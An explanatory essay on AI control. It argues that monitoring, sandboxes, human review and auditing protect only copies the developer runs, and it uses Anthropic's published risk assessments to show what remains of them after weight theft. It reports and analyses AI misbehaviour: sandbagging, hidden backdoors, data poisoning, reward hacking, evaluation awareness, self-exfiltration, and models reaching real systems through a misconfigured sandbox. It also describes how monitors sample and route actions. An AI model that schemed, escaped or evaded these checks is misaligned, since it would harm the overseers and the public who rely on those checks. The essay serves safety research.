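# AI control and the assumption that only the developer runs the model

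## What is AI control, and what does it mean for the developer to run the model?

AI control is a field of AI safety research that aims to make a powerful AI model safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm. Its methods are using software to check the model's output, having people review suspicious cases, and restricting what the model can access. Researchers work on control because they cannot yet reliably show that a model has the aims its developer intended.

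All of these methods need an operator, usually the company that built the model, which keeps the model to itself and sells access over the internet. Anyone who obtains a copy and runs it elsewhere can leave out the monitoring.

### One request, from the user to the model and back

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, given by a number called a weight, and training adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs improve. A finished model is a set of files holding billions of weights, plus a comparatively short program for doing arithmetic with them. The files are expensive to produce, though copying them costs very little. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading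 system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Suppose a programmer asks a company's model to fix a bug in a website. The programmer's computer sends the request to the company's server. The server checks the account, may record the request, and may pass it through a filter that screens for signs of misuse. It then adds some of the company's standing instructions and sends the whole text to the model.

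The computer then runs the trained model to produce outputs, which is called inference. It turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they give an answer. To repair a website, the model also has to output commands, such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out these commands and feeds the results back to the model. The company can confine that software to a sandbox, a closed environment with, for example, no way to post to the internet. It can also pass the finished answer through another filter before the programmer sees it.

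If θ is the weights and *x* is the programmer's request, inference alone computes *f*(*x*, θ). The programmer receives something closer to *g*(*f*(*h*(*x*), θ)), where *h* is everything the company does to the request and *g* is everything it does to the output. With an agent, a model that acts in many steps, this process repeats many times. Someone who copies θ can compute *f*, but *h* and *g* stay on the company's servers, so the new holder would have to write replacements or do without them. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with an interface, content processing and other software.

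The operator is whoever runs the inference and so chooses *h* and *g*. In most commercial arrangements the developer is the operator, as a simplified version of the scale of access in the *International AI Safety Report* makes plain:

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example | Who runs the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Developer |
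| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Developer |
| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Developer |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also train the model further for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Developer |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Anyone with enough computing power |

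Two details complicate the last column. First, a customer who reaches the model through a programming interface may write much of the software around it, including the tools an agent uses, but the developer still sees each request and can filter it, log it or close the account. Second, a developer that rents chips in another firm's data centre is still the operator as long as its own software handles the model's inputs and outputs.

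Developers run new models internally before launching them publicly, including for research on the next model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that staff could misuse a model at this stage, and that a model with unintended goals could sabotage research. Control measures are therefore useful before a model has any customers. METR adds that withdrawing a model from public access ends the risk from outside users, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the developer holds the weights without strong security.

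### Alignment and control

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. "Control" has several meanings in the literature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean monitoring any system after its creation and intervening where necessary. Researchers who work on AI control in the narrower sense add the pessimistic assumption that the model may be working against the people who oversee it.

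Roughly, an aligned model does not try to cause harm, while control limits how much harm a model can cause even if it tries. In the website example, an aligned model repairs the fault because the programmer wants it repaired. A misaligned model might try to leave a hidden way into the site. Effective control would mostly stop it, because a reviewer reads the new code before it goes live and the sandbox keeps the model away from customer records.

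Developers want both because each is unreliable. The main method of alignment training rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, but those ratings are an imperfect guide to good behaviour. For example, models trained this way sometimes flatter their users. Checking the result is harder still, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Apollo Research's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. Apollo found that the model often stated that it was being evaluated, and concluded that the tests could not offer reliable evidence about the model's alignment. This leaves the developer without a good way to find out whether the model is misaligned, and control is meant for this situation.

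Control also has weaknesses. Human reviewers are too slow for many uses and tend to trust automated systems too much. A sandbox without internet access can't be used for jobs that need it. Monitors that read a chain of thought miss things, and developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which makes the oversight hard for people to verify. A company that relied on control alone would risk its monitors falling behind a model that improves every few months.

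Control also doesn't carry over when a model's weights are stolen, because it depends on the operator's arrangements. Whatever alignment a developer achieves is a property of the weights, so it goes wherever they go, at least until someone trains it away.

### Three kinds of protection

Protections *in the weights* are the lasting effects of training. The familiar example is training a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Developers can also limit what a model knows, either by filtering out training data such as virology papers or by using later training to suppress what the model has learned, which is called unlearning. All of these change θ in the notation above, as does alignment.

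Protections *around the model* change *h* and *g*. According to Bengio and colleagues, whoever deploys a model can monitor the hardware, the users' behaviour, the inputs and outputs, the chain of thought, and the computations inside the network. If the operator sees something suspicious, they can log it, block or alter the output, alert a person, or shut the system down. Human review and sandboxes are also protections around the model, as is nearly everything that researchers mean by AI control.

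A monitor that reads the network's internal computations is a separate program, although it can look like part of the model, and it runs only if the operator runs it. A standing instruction to avoid some topic is also separate if the company's server adds it to each request, so a copy of the model on another server doesn't receive it. A refusal trained into the weights, however, is copied with the files.

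Protections *in the wider world* do not depend on who runs the model. Firms that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Hospitals and banks can require a second proof of identity at login and keep backups offline. Laws can penalise misuse, and scarce computing power limits how many copies anyone can run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) cautions that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm. The *Singapore Consensus* nevertheless made societal resilience a separate research area in 2026, because growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

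Safety engineers often combine protections so that if one fails, others remain. This is called defence in depth, and it works best when the protections fail independently. On the developer's own servers, monitors that miss different things may provide this kind of defence. They provide none against a copy of the model running elsewhere, because copying the model to other servers bypasses all of them at once.

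### How a developer stops being the only operator

Weight theft is copying a model's weights without the developer's permission. The thief may be an insider, such as an employee with access to the files, or an outsider, from an amateur hacker to a state. Bengio and colleagues judge that theft could be worse than open release in one respect. A developer planning an open release can prepare by filtering the training data or releasing the model in stages, but a stolen model may not have been prepared this way. The thief also would not face the commercial, legal and reputational pressures that push a legitimate company towards caution. METR also warns about theft of "algorithmic secrets", the research methods that would let a rival train an equivalent model.

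In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to machines its developer does not control. METR lists this among the things a misaligned agent might attempt during internal use, along with recruiting human supporters. Control measures such as monitors and sandboxes exist partly to prevent self-exfiltration, but if they fail once, they no longer apply to the escaped copy.

In other cases, the developer consents to someone else running the model. Under licensed hosting, a second company or a government runs it by agreement. How much control the developer gives up depends on the terms, as OpenAI's early 2026 deal with the US Department of War (the Defense Department) illustrates. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with "a safety stack that we run", including classifiers that the company can update, and rules out placing models on edge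 devices, meaning computers at the point of use. OpenAI says this architecture lets it verify for itself that its conditions hold. If the model ran on the customer's own device, the customer could remove the classifiers. This is the company's own account of its contract, but it shows a developer treating its role as operator as a safeguard in itself. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* also mentions a new partnership to run OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud for business customers. Whether such an arrangement makes the host an operator depends on whose software handles the requests.

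Open release goes furthest, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. This is irreversible, since hosting sites can take a model down but cannot delete the copies people have already made. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If that gap persists, even a developer that guards its weights perfectly has at most about a year before models of similar ability are running without its monitoring.

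Distillation reproduces a model's abilities without copying its weights. Someone collects the model's outputs and trains a second model, the "student", to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The student has its own weights, so protections in the original weights may not carry over. Distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing models, since it needs a model to imitate, but it can spread their abilities to people who have only had ordinary customer access.

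### A safety argument and the copy outside it

Before using a risky system, a developer may write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A developer relying on control might accept that the model may attempt something harmful, but argue that the chance of a catastrophe is acceptably low because every action the model takes passes through a monitor, the monitor catches most harmful attempts, and staff respond before much damage occurs. Each of these claims may be true on the developer's servers, but the conclusion does not follow for a copy of the model that runs without the monitor.

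The total risk from a model is roughly *R* = *R*₁ + *p* × *R*₂, where *R*₁ is the risk from the copies the developer runs, *p* is the chance that someone else runs the model without the developer's protections, and *R*₂ is the risk if that happens. Evidence about monitoring helps to estimate *R*₁. If *R*₁ were 0.1%, *p* 10% and *R*₂ 5% (invented figures), the total would be 0.6%, and unmonitored copies would account for five-sixths of it. Improving the developer's monitoring enough to halve *R*₁ would lower the total only to 0.55%.

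In an October 2024 post in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun argues that models that scheme against their developers will probably be very capable, so institutions with leading hacking abilities will spend heavily to steal them, or to steal enough insight to rebuild them. Braun adds that developers are not on course to stop such attackers in the coming years, and that control work will not prevent a stolen model from causing significant harm. Braun concludes that control will be useful in that period only if some special condition holds, such as one that makes a step in this argument fail.

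In terms of the sum above, Braun makes the empirical claim that *p* and *R*₂ are both large. Even if this is right, the first term does not vanish, because a developer whose weights have leaked will normally keep running the model. The open question is how much of a safety argument built on monitoring still holds once an unmonitored copy exists. The part that still holds is the argument's residual assurance.

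## Which steps of a control scheme need the developer to be running the model?

If a model is stolen, the steps of a safety argument that require the developer to be running it no longer apply to the stolen copy. Nearly every step in a control scheme uses one of five powers that come with running the model. The operator can send every output through a monitor, hold back an action until someone approves it, keep logs, choose what each running copy of the model sees, and withdraw or retrain the model. The five schemes below combine these powers in different ways, and all assume a developer willing to use them.

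### Trusted monitoring

In trusted monitoring, a weaker model checks the work of a stronger one. The developer first has to choose a monitor and find reason to believe that it isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 monitored its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted its older models mainly because staff had spent dozens of hours reading their evaluations, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use.

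Once the monitor is in place, the operator's software sends it each request *x* and the strong model's output *y*, and the monitor returns a suspicion score *M*(*x*, *y*). The software lets the output through if the score is below a threshold *t*, and holds it, replaces it or passes it to a person if the score is above *t*. In the notation of the previous section, *M* and *t* are part of *g*, the processing that the company applies to outputs, so a computer that calculates only *f*, the model's own arithmetic, does not run the monitor.

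A monitor can check an action before it takes effect, which requires the operator to have the power to hold the action back, or afterwards, which requires logs and some way to undo the damage. Anthropic's April 2026 update on the risks of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, described mostly checking afterwards. The company argued that this suits actions whose consequences staff can reverse, and actions that do little harm compared with the benefit of catching a misaligned model.

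Operators do not always have every monitor check everything. In April one of Anthropic's monitors checked a 25% sample of the steps in which the company's most widely used internal agents took an action. Such a sample covers most of the work, because most tasks have many steps and the monitor is also given what came before the step it is checking. If the software picks steps independently, the chance that it picks at least one from a ten-step task is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

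Routing also works only if every copy runs through the monitored service, and a developer has to enforce this even among its own staff. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions controls that the company was building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic can do this because its employees use its inference software, which a thief would not use.

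### Auditing by an untrusted model

A trusted model may be too weak to understand the work of the model it checks. The operator can then use an untrusted model as the auditor, often another copy of the model being checked. The auditor might share any hidden aims the first model has, so the operator has to add further checks on the auditor.

The operator starts a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the task, as an auditor and asks it to look for faults in the finished work. The operator can remove signs of which model did the work, and can mix in work where staff have planted faults, without telling the auditor which pieces these are. If the auditor reports only 60 of 100 planted faults, the operator knows that its approval is weak evidence that work is sound. The operator also limits how the copies can communicate, and has people or other models check a sample of the verdicts.

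The scheme depends on the two copies failing independently. Anthropic says that agents that misbehave only very rarely can help supervise other agents, provided their failures are independent. Suppose each copy fails on 1% of tasks. If the failures are independent, both copies fail on the same task 0.01% of the time. If the same feature of a task makes both fail, they fail together 1% of the time and the auditor adds no protection. An operator can't guarantee independence but can make it more likely by showing the two copies different material.

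Controlling what copies see can also help a developer catch them coordinating. In its February report, Anthropic pointed out that copies of its model working in separate sessions could reach one another only through channels such as code and internal messages, which are plain text that staff or monitors read. The company therefore expected someone to notice if a harmful plan spread to hundreds of copies over a few days.

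Anthropic also ran some small tests of the auditor's honesty. In each scenario, a model acting as a monitor had a possible reason to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. The company saw nothing concerning, but it had only a few cases, they were probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading. Running such a test requires control of both copies.

### Human review of a limited share of outputs

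People can read only a tiny part of what a widely used model produces, so the operator has to choose which outputs to have reviewed. The operator's software records the outputs, ranks them by how suspicious they look and queues the highest-ranked ones. Reviewers read as many as they have time for and decide what to do about each.

In February Anthropic ran such a queue for Claude Code, its coding agent. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands, and it flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. A control researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, a number that rose to about 50 by April.

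Ranking makes it worthwhile to read so few outputs. As an invented example, suppose reviewers have time for one output in a thousand, and one output in the pile is harmful. If they choose at random, they have a 0.1% chance of reading it. If a monitor ranks the pile and puts harmful outputs in the top thousandth nine times out of ten, reviewers who read the top thousandth have a 90% chance. Human review on this scale therefore needs routing and logs before any person is involved.

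Review can also happen before an output has any effect. At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report on models that companies use internally, proposes going further by limiting the percentage of critical code that an internal model may write by itself, and requiring strict review and authorisation before anyone uses that code.

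Unlike the earlier steps, reviewing code changes does not strictly need the developer to run the model. The owner of a codebase can refuse a change no matter which model wrote it or where that model was running. If the model is stolen, the owner can still review its changes, but that review is then a protection in the wider world, and the developer has no say in whether it happens.

### Sandboxes and blocked actions

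A sandbox restricts the software that carries out the model's commands. The operator decides which files, tools and networks that software can reach. When the model outputs a command, the software checks it against a list of permitted commands or passes it to a classifier (a small program or model that sorts inputs into categories), then runs the command or blocks it.

Anthropic says it built a classifier of this kind in the summer of 2026 for the environments where it tests new models. If a model tries to leave its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

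Different parties can run the sandbox and the model. Outside organisations test some of Anthropic's unreleased models in their own sandboxes, while Anthropic runs the inference. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a misconfigured environment of this kind had given its models internet access, and that the models had entered real computer systems without permission. It has since asked testers to connect the sandbox, by default, only to the interface through which it exchanges text with the model, to keep the access keys outside the sandbox, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

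The arrangement divides the operator's powers between Anthropic and the tester. Anthropic can still see the requests and refuse to answer them, but it relies on the tester to keep the sandbox closed. Whoever runs a stolen copy controls both the model and its surroundings, and has not promised anyone to keep a sandbox closed.

### What happens after something is caught

Detection prevents little harm unless someone acts on it. In its April update, Anthropic says it expects an investigation to lead staff to reverse the effects of the action, search for similar actions and reverse those too. They would then patch the security or monitoring that had let the original action through, change the training of future models, and look for the underlying cause.

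The search requires logs, and reversing the effects requires access to the systems the model changed. Stix and colleagues list other tools for this stage, such as audit trails, limits on how many requests a user can send, access tokens that expire, and automatic lockouts. All of them work at the developer's interface, which someone with a stolen copy doesn't need to use.

The most powerful response is to withdraw or change the model. Anthropic wrote that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to remove a model from important uses, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. An imperfect monitor can therefore still be valuable, because a misaligned model may make many attempts and the developer needs to catch only a few to change how it treats every copy it runs.

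The developer can also undo training that has gone wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs that Mythos Preview was learning to reward-hack (earn rewards in training without doing the task properly). The company discarded three days of training by going back to a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks. If someone had stolen the weights on the third day, the thief's copy would have kept the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty with open-weight models, where nobody can make the holders of downloaded copies install a fix, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can give every user a fix at once.

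A bank attacked by a stolen model might detect the attack and tell the developer. The developer could use what it learned to retrain its own copies of the model, but it could not switch off the copy attacking the bank.

### Schemes and powers compared

The table sets each scheme against the powers it uses. A dash means that the scheme can work without that power.

| Scheme | Route outputs | Hold back actions | Keep logs | Choose what copies see | Withdraw or retrain |
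|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitoring | Needed | Needed to check beforehand | Needed to check afterwards | – | – |
| Untrusted-model auditing | Needed | Needed to check beforehand | Needed | Needed | – |
| Human review of a limited share | Needed | Needed to check beforehand | Needed | – | – |
| Sandbox with blocked actions | Needed | Needed | – | Needed | – |
| Response after a catch | – | Helpful | Needed | – | Needed |
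| **Developer's power over a stolen copy** | None | None | None | None | None |

Every entry in the bottom row is the same because all of these powers come from running the inference. After a theft, the developer still has its logs from before the theft and its own copy of the same weights, which it can keep studying. These provide information about the stolen model but no way to stop it.

Someone who steals the model gains the powers that come with running it, and could in principle set up all five schemes. The thief might want some of them, since a misaligned model could sabotage its new holder too. But monitoring takes extra computing power, and a thief who did monitor the model would presumably watch for harm to their own systems and ignore harm to everyone else.

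### One coding task on two clusters

Suppose an online shop wants to fix a bug that keeps logging its customers out. It could use the developer's coding agent or a cheaper service that, unknown to the shop, runs on stolen weights. Suppose also that the model is misaligned and, along with the fix, adds a hidden account that would let an outsider into the site.

| Step | On the developer's servers | On the thief's cluster |
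|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | The server logs it and adds the company's standing instructions | The model receives whatever text the thief's software passes on |
| The model opens files | The sandbox offers the login code and no customer records | The model can open everything that the shop has shared |
| The model tries to contact an unknown website | The software refuses and alerts a person | The command runs |
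| The model writes its code | Repair plus hidden account | Repair plus hidden account |
| A trusted model scores the code | The score is high, so the software holds the code | No monitor runs |
| Another copy audits the code | It reports that the repair does not need the new account | No auditor runs |
| A person reads the flagged code | The reviewer rejects it | Nobody reads it unless the shop does |
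| The response | Staff search the logs for similar accounts, warn other customers and suspend the model | The model keeps running |

The developer's column shows every safeguard working as intended, which no developer can count on, but the comparison still shows when each one is lost on the thief's cluster. Logging and standing instructions are lost first, before the model has done anything. The sandbox is lost when the model opens its first file. The monitor, the auditor and the reviewer would each have acted on the finished code, but the thief's cluster sends it straight to the shop.

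Only the writing of the code is the same in both columns, and even that is a simplification. The two copies receive different instructions and see different files, so their outputs would probably differ. They have the same tendencies because they have the same weights. If training had made the model unwilling to create hidden accounts, both copies would start out unwilling.

The shop's own code review, if it has one, also works equally well in both cases. But the shop might have relied on the service to check the code, and it has no way of knowing that the cheaper service does no checking.

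### Results about a system and results about weights

A control evaluation tests whether the operator's safeguards would hold if the model were deliberately working against them. Stix and colleagues expect that companies will probably need such evaluations, in case a scheming model passes the tests designed to detect it.

Let *s* be everything around the model, including the monitors, the sandbox, the reviewers and the rules for responding. A successful evaluation supports the claim that *R*(θ, *s*) ≤ ε, where *R*(θ, *s*) is the risk from running the weights θ in *s* and ε is some small number. A thief runs θ in different surroundings, *s*′, and the evaluation result implies nothing about *R*(θ, *s*′). The evaluation may have succeeded because the model is harmless, or because the safeguards contained a dangerous model, which is the case control is designed for.

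A monitoring result can change while the model stays the same. In its April update, Anthropic reported running two versions of a monitor on artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour. The version that gave an immediate verdict flagged 92% of them, and the version that first reasoned in writing flagged all of them. The improvement came entirely from the setup around the model, so a thief who copied Mythos Preview's weights would not have obtained it.

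Companies also sell the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has classifiers that block prohibited hacking requests, and Mythos 5 doesn't. A test of how often Fable 5 helps with an attack measures the model together with its classifiers, so the result can't be applied to Mythos 5, let alone to a stolen copy.

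An alignment finding is different in kind, because it concerns what the model tends to do. Roughly, the risk that a model causes harm on its own initiative is *a* × *u*, where *a* is the chance that it attempts something harmful and *u* is the chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards. Alignment lowers *a*, and control lowers *u*. Consider two developers, with invented figures:

| | Chance of an attempt (*a*) | Chance it gets past the safeguards (*u*) | Risk at the developer | Risk after a theft (*u* = 100%) |
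|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer relying on control | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Developer relying on alignment | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two models are equally safe on their developers' servers, but after a theft one is fifty times as risky as the other. This calculation excludes harmful requests from the thief, which would add to the risk in both cases.

Alignment findings come from tests, which cover only some of the situations a model might meet. There is some evidence that the findings carry over from one setting to another. Anthropic reported that the behaviour of its earlier models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing, staff use and customer use. But Anthropic or its partners were serving the models in all of those settings. In a later exercise, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to misbehave only in conditions that the company's current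 internal use did not produce, and its alignment audit failed to detect the problem. A thief may well put a model into conditions that nobody has tested.

Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain them. Once a thief has fine-tuned the model to behave differently, a finding about the model's alignment applies only to the developer's copy.

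## What is left of a published risk assessment when the monitoring is removed?

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report estimates the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by its models, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, and lists the reasons for its estimate. Some of the reasons describe the model and others describe the safeguards Anthropic puts around it, so the two kinds can be considered separately.

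Sabotage here means tampering by a model that has extensive access inside an organisation and acts on its own initiative, altering the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible". It believed the same rating would hold across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The rating does not extend to a stolen copy, because a thief would have the model without the practices.

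### The eight pathways

Anthropic describes eight pathways that could lead to a catastrophe. None would cause mass deaths directly, but each would create the conditions for a later disaster. For each pathway, the company rates how much reassurance it takes from different "mitigating factors". One is lack of propensity, meaning that the model does not tend to act in the way the pathway describes.

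| Pathway | Misaligned actions needed | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other moderate or strong factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quietly doing poor work across safety research ("sandbagging") | Many, simple | Strong | Weak | – |
| 2. Sabotaging selected safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | – |
| 3. Hiding backdoors in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security defences |
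| 4. Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate number, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate | – |
| 5. Self-exfiltration and independent operation | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | High odds of detection; limited stakes |
| 6. Running unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak | – |
| 7. Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | – |
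| 8. Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak | Limited opportunities to act |

Anthropic rates lack of propensity higher than monitoring on four pathways and the same on the rest. It never rates monitoring as strong. This might encourage someone worried about model theft, because deleting the monitoring column leaves the higher-rated column in place.

But the ratings are words, not numbers, so they can't be subtracted from one another. The factors also support each other. Anthropic says that its assessment of most pathways relies on its expectations from earlier models, its alignment findings, its safeguards and its findings about the model's abilities, and that a substantial change to any one of them could increase the risk substantially. Removing the monitoring is a substantial change to the safeguards.

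How much the monitoring matters depends on how many misaligned actions a pathway needs. To damage safety research by doing poor work, a model would have to do it constantly across many sessions, and Anthropic would expect its alignment tests to detect such a consistent tendency. Sabotaging one important experiment takes only a few actions, and a model that almost always behaves well might still attempt it in an unusual situation that no test had reproduced. For pathways like this, Anthropic relies more on catching the attempt.

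Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one session out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 sessions would miss this tendency about nine times in ten. Over a million sessions of real use, the model would make about 100 attempts. A monitor with only a 5% chance of catching each attempt would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one, and staff could then search for the others. If the model were stolen, it could make the same 100 attempts on the thief's servers without Anthropic learning of any of them.

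### Sorting the factors

The written analysis of each pathway includes weaker factors that Anthropic's summary table leaves out. The next table sorts the main factors by whether they belong to the weights, to Anthropic's operation, or to the setting, meaning the organisation or society where someone uses the model.

| Mitigating factor | Belongs to | What remains for a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
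| Lack of propensity | Weights | Most of it in familiar situations, until the thief retrains the model |
| Limited skill at long or covert tasks | Weights | Most of it, though the thief can help with whatever the model finds hard |
| Monitoring of internal use, and review of code changes | Anthropic's operation | Only what Anthropic learned from it before the theft |
| Filters and spot checks on training data | Anthropic's operation | Nothing, because the thief chooses any new training data |
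| Terms of service | Anthropic's operation | Nothing in practice |
| People taking part in all critical safety research | Setting | Nothing, unless the thief works the same way |
| Standard defences against backdoors | Setting | Whatever the organisation under attack has installed |
| Governments' cautious use of AI | Setting | The caution of other governments, if a government is the thief |
| Limited stakes of an escape | Weights and setting | Depends on the model and on who runs it |

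Monitoring produces evidence about the model as well as blocking harm, and that evidence remains useful after the monitoring is removed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, argues that if earlier models had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals, staff would have expected to see warning signs during the models' heavy use. The absence of such signs is evidence about the weights, so it still applies after a theft if the thief has not changed them. But the thief's use of the model adds nothing to this evidence, since the thief is unlikely to report what the model does.

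Removing the monitoring also changes which pathways matter. The first six concern use inside Anthropic, where Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the total sabotage risk to arise because its models get powerful access there early, large amounts of computing power are available, and sabotage could affect later models. A stolen copy running on a thief's cluster can't spoil Anthropic's experiments or poison its training data, so most of those six risks are smaller for that copy.

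Other dangers take their place, since a thief might use the model to break into computer systems, help design weapons, or run an AI research programme with no safety staff. The April update states that its threat model excludes intentional misuse. For chemical and biological weapons, which the February report covers separately, Anthropic relies on classifiers that screen requests as they arrive, manual vetting of the users it exempts from them, and measures against theft of the weights. A thief who has the weights has already got past the measures against theft and doesn't need to run the classifiers. The part of the sabotage assessment that still holds therefore covers only whether an unmodified copy would start doing serious harm without anyone asking it to.

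### Small changes to the weights

Even this narrow answer depends on the thief not modifying the model. Anthropic says that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment, so it expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model to need a new assessment. It exempts very small "patches" that use less than 5% of the computing power that went into fine-tuning the original, provided there is good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours of interest. A thief could easily stay under 5%, but one who fine-tunes the model to make it more obedient is trying to cause a substantial change, so the exemption would not apply.

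Anthropic also tested two variants of its own models that show what mild retraining can do. One was an Opus model trained to refuse fewer requests. The company uses such variants partly to estimate the worst case if someone stole a model or bypassed its refusals. In automated tests, the variant almost never refused openly, even when its standing instructions told it to. It was also significantly more willing to go along with instructions that said it had already copied its own weights out of the company. Measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of other recent Claude models.

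The other variant was Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified government work. It cooperated significantly more often with requests that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended. Measures of deception and sabotage hardly changed.

In both cases, retraining greatly weakened the model's refusals but had much less effect on what it did on its own initiative. This is modest evidence that part of the propensity finding can still hold after light retraining. However, Anthropic relied on brief behavioural tests and had trained both variants for legitimate purposes. A thief who deliberately trained a model to deceive people could get a very different result.

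### Copies that Anthropic does not watch closely

Some copies of Claude already run with little of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its own staff. In February Anthropic said that it did not monitor outside users' copies for sabotage, apart from ordinary channels through which users and researchers could voluntarily report problems. Customers' copies still differed from stolen ones, because Anthropic had other safeguards, such as the classifiers for weapons-related requests, and could withdraw a model from sale.

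Two of the eight pathways concern outside organisations. Anthropic admits that it can monitor its models far less at rival AI developers than internally, yet it still rates monitoring there as a moderate factor. It reasons that the rival's staff would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards catastrophe in the model's visible reasoning or clumsy actions. This part of the rating depends on whoever is running the model, so some of it could also apply to a thief who supervised the model carefully. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use its models to develop competing frontier models, but it counts this as only a weak factor because customers' privacy limits enforcement.

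Anthropic thinks that major governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk outside AI developers. It worries that a model could choose what information reaches decision-makers to serve its own ends. This would take many separate acts, so Anthropic considers the model's lack of propensity to act this way largely sufficient to rule the risk out. It adds that governments tend to adopt new technology cautiously, which limits what a model could influence.

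Anthropic is less sure about the risk that an adversary has planted a backdoor in the model's behaviour that would be triggered in government use. It has seen no successful attack of this kind and thinks one is unlikely to work. But it has a limited view of how governments use its models, which makes it harder to test them under realistic conditions before deployment. It would know even less about the conditions in which a thief ran a stolen model.

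Anthropic acknowledges in its October 2026 filing for a share offering that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. For unmonitored copies, the company already depends mainly on the model's alignment and on other people noticing trouble. These copies resemble a stolen one in this respect, except that Anthropic has usually chosen who runs them.

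### Self-exfiltration and "limited stakes"

Pathway 5 is the only one of the eight in which the model leaves Anthropic's computers. Anthropic imagines Claude Opus 4.6 copying weights to an outside server, setting up the software to run there, and paying for or stealing more computing power. The company says the escaped model could then operate without monitoring or other safeguards, which would raise its odds of causing harm. But it describes the stakes as limited, because such a copy seemed less able to cause catastrophic or irreversible harm than a model following most of the other pathways.

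The analysis has five mitigating factors. They look different if the model has already escaped, and different again if a person has stolen it.

| Factor | Anthropic's rating | After the model escapes by itself | After a person steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | No longer applies | Does not cover the thief's use |
| Lack of propensity | Moderate | In serious doubt | Applies until the thief retrains the model |
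| Limited stakes | Moderate | Depends on the model's abilities | Depends on the thief's aims and resources as well |
| Extra security on the weights | Weak | Has failed | Has failed |
| Poor ability to fund and maintain itself | Weak | Still applies | Matters little, because the thief can do both |

A model's escape is evidence against the claim that it lacks a propensity to misbehave. A low estimate of how often models try to escape is useful beforehand, but it is little help in predicting how a model that has just escaped will behave. Theft by a person does not raise the same doubt, because it is not evidence about the model's aims.

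Anthropic thought there was a substantial chance that an escaped Opus 4.6 would shut down because it ran out of money or hit technical errors. A criminal group or a government could pay the bills, fix the errors and give the model tasks within its abilities. So a model that would soon fail on its own might be dangerous when competent people run it.

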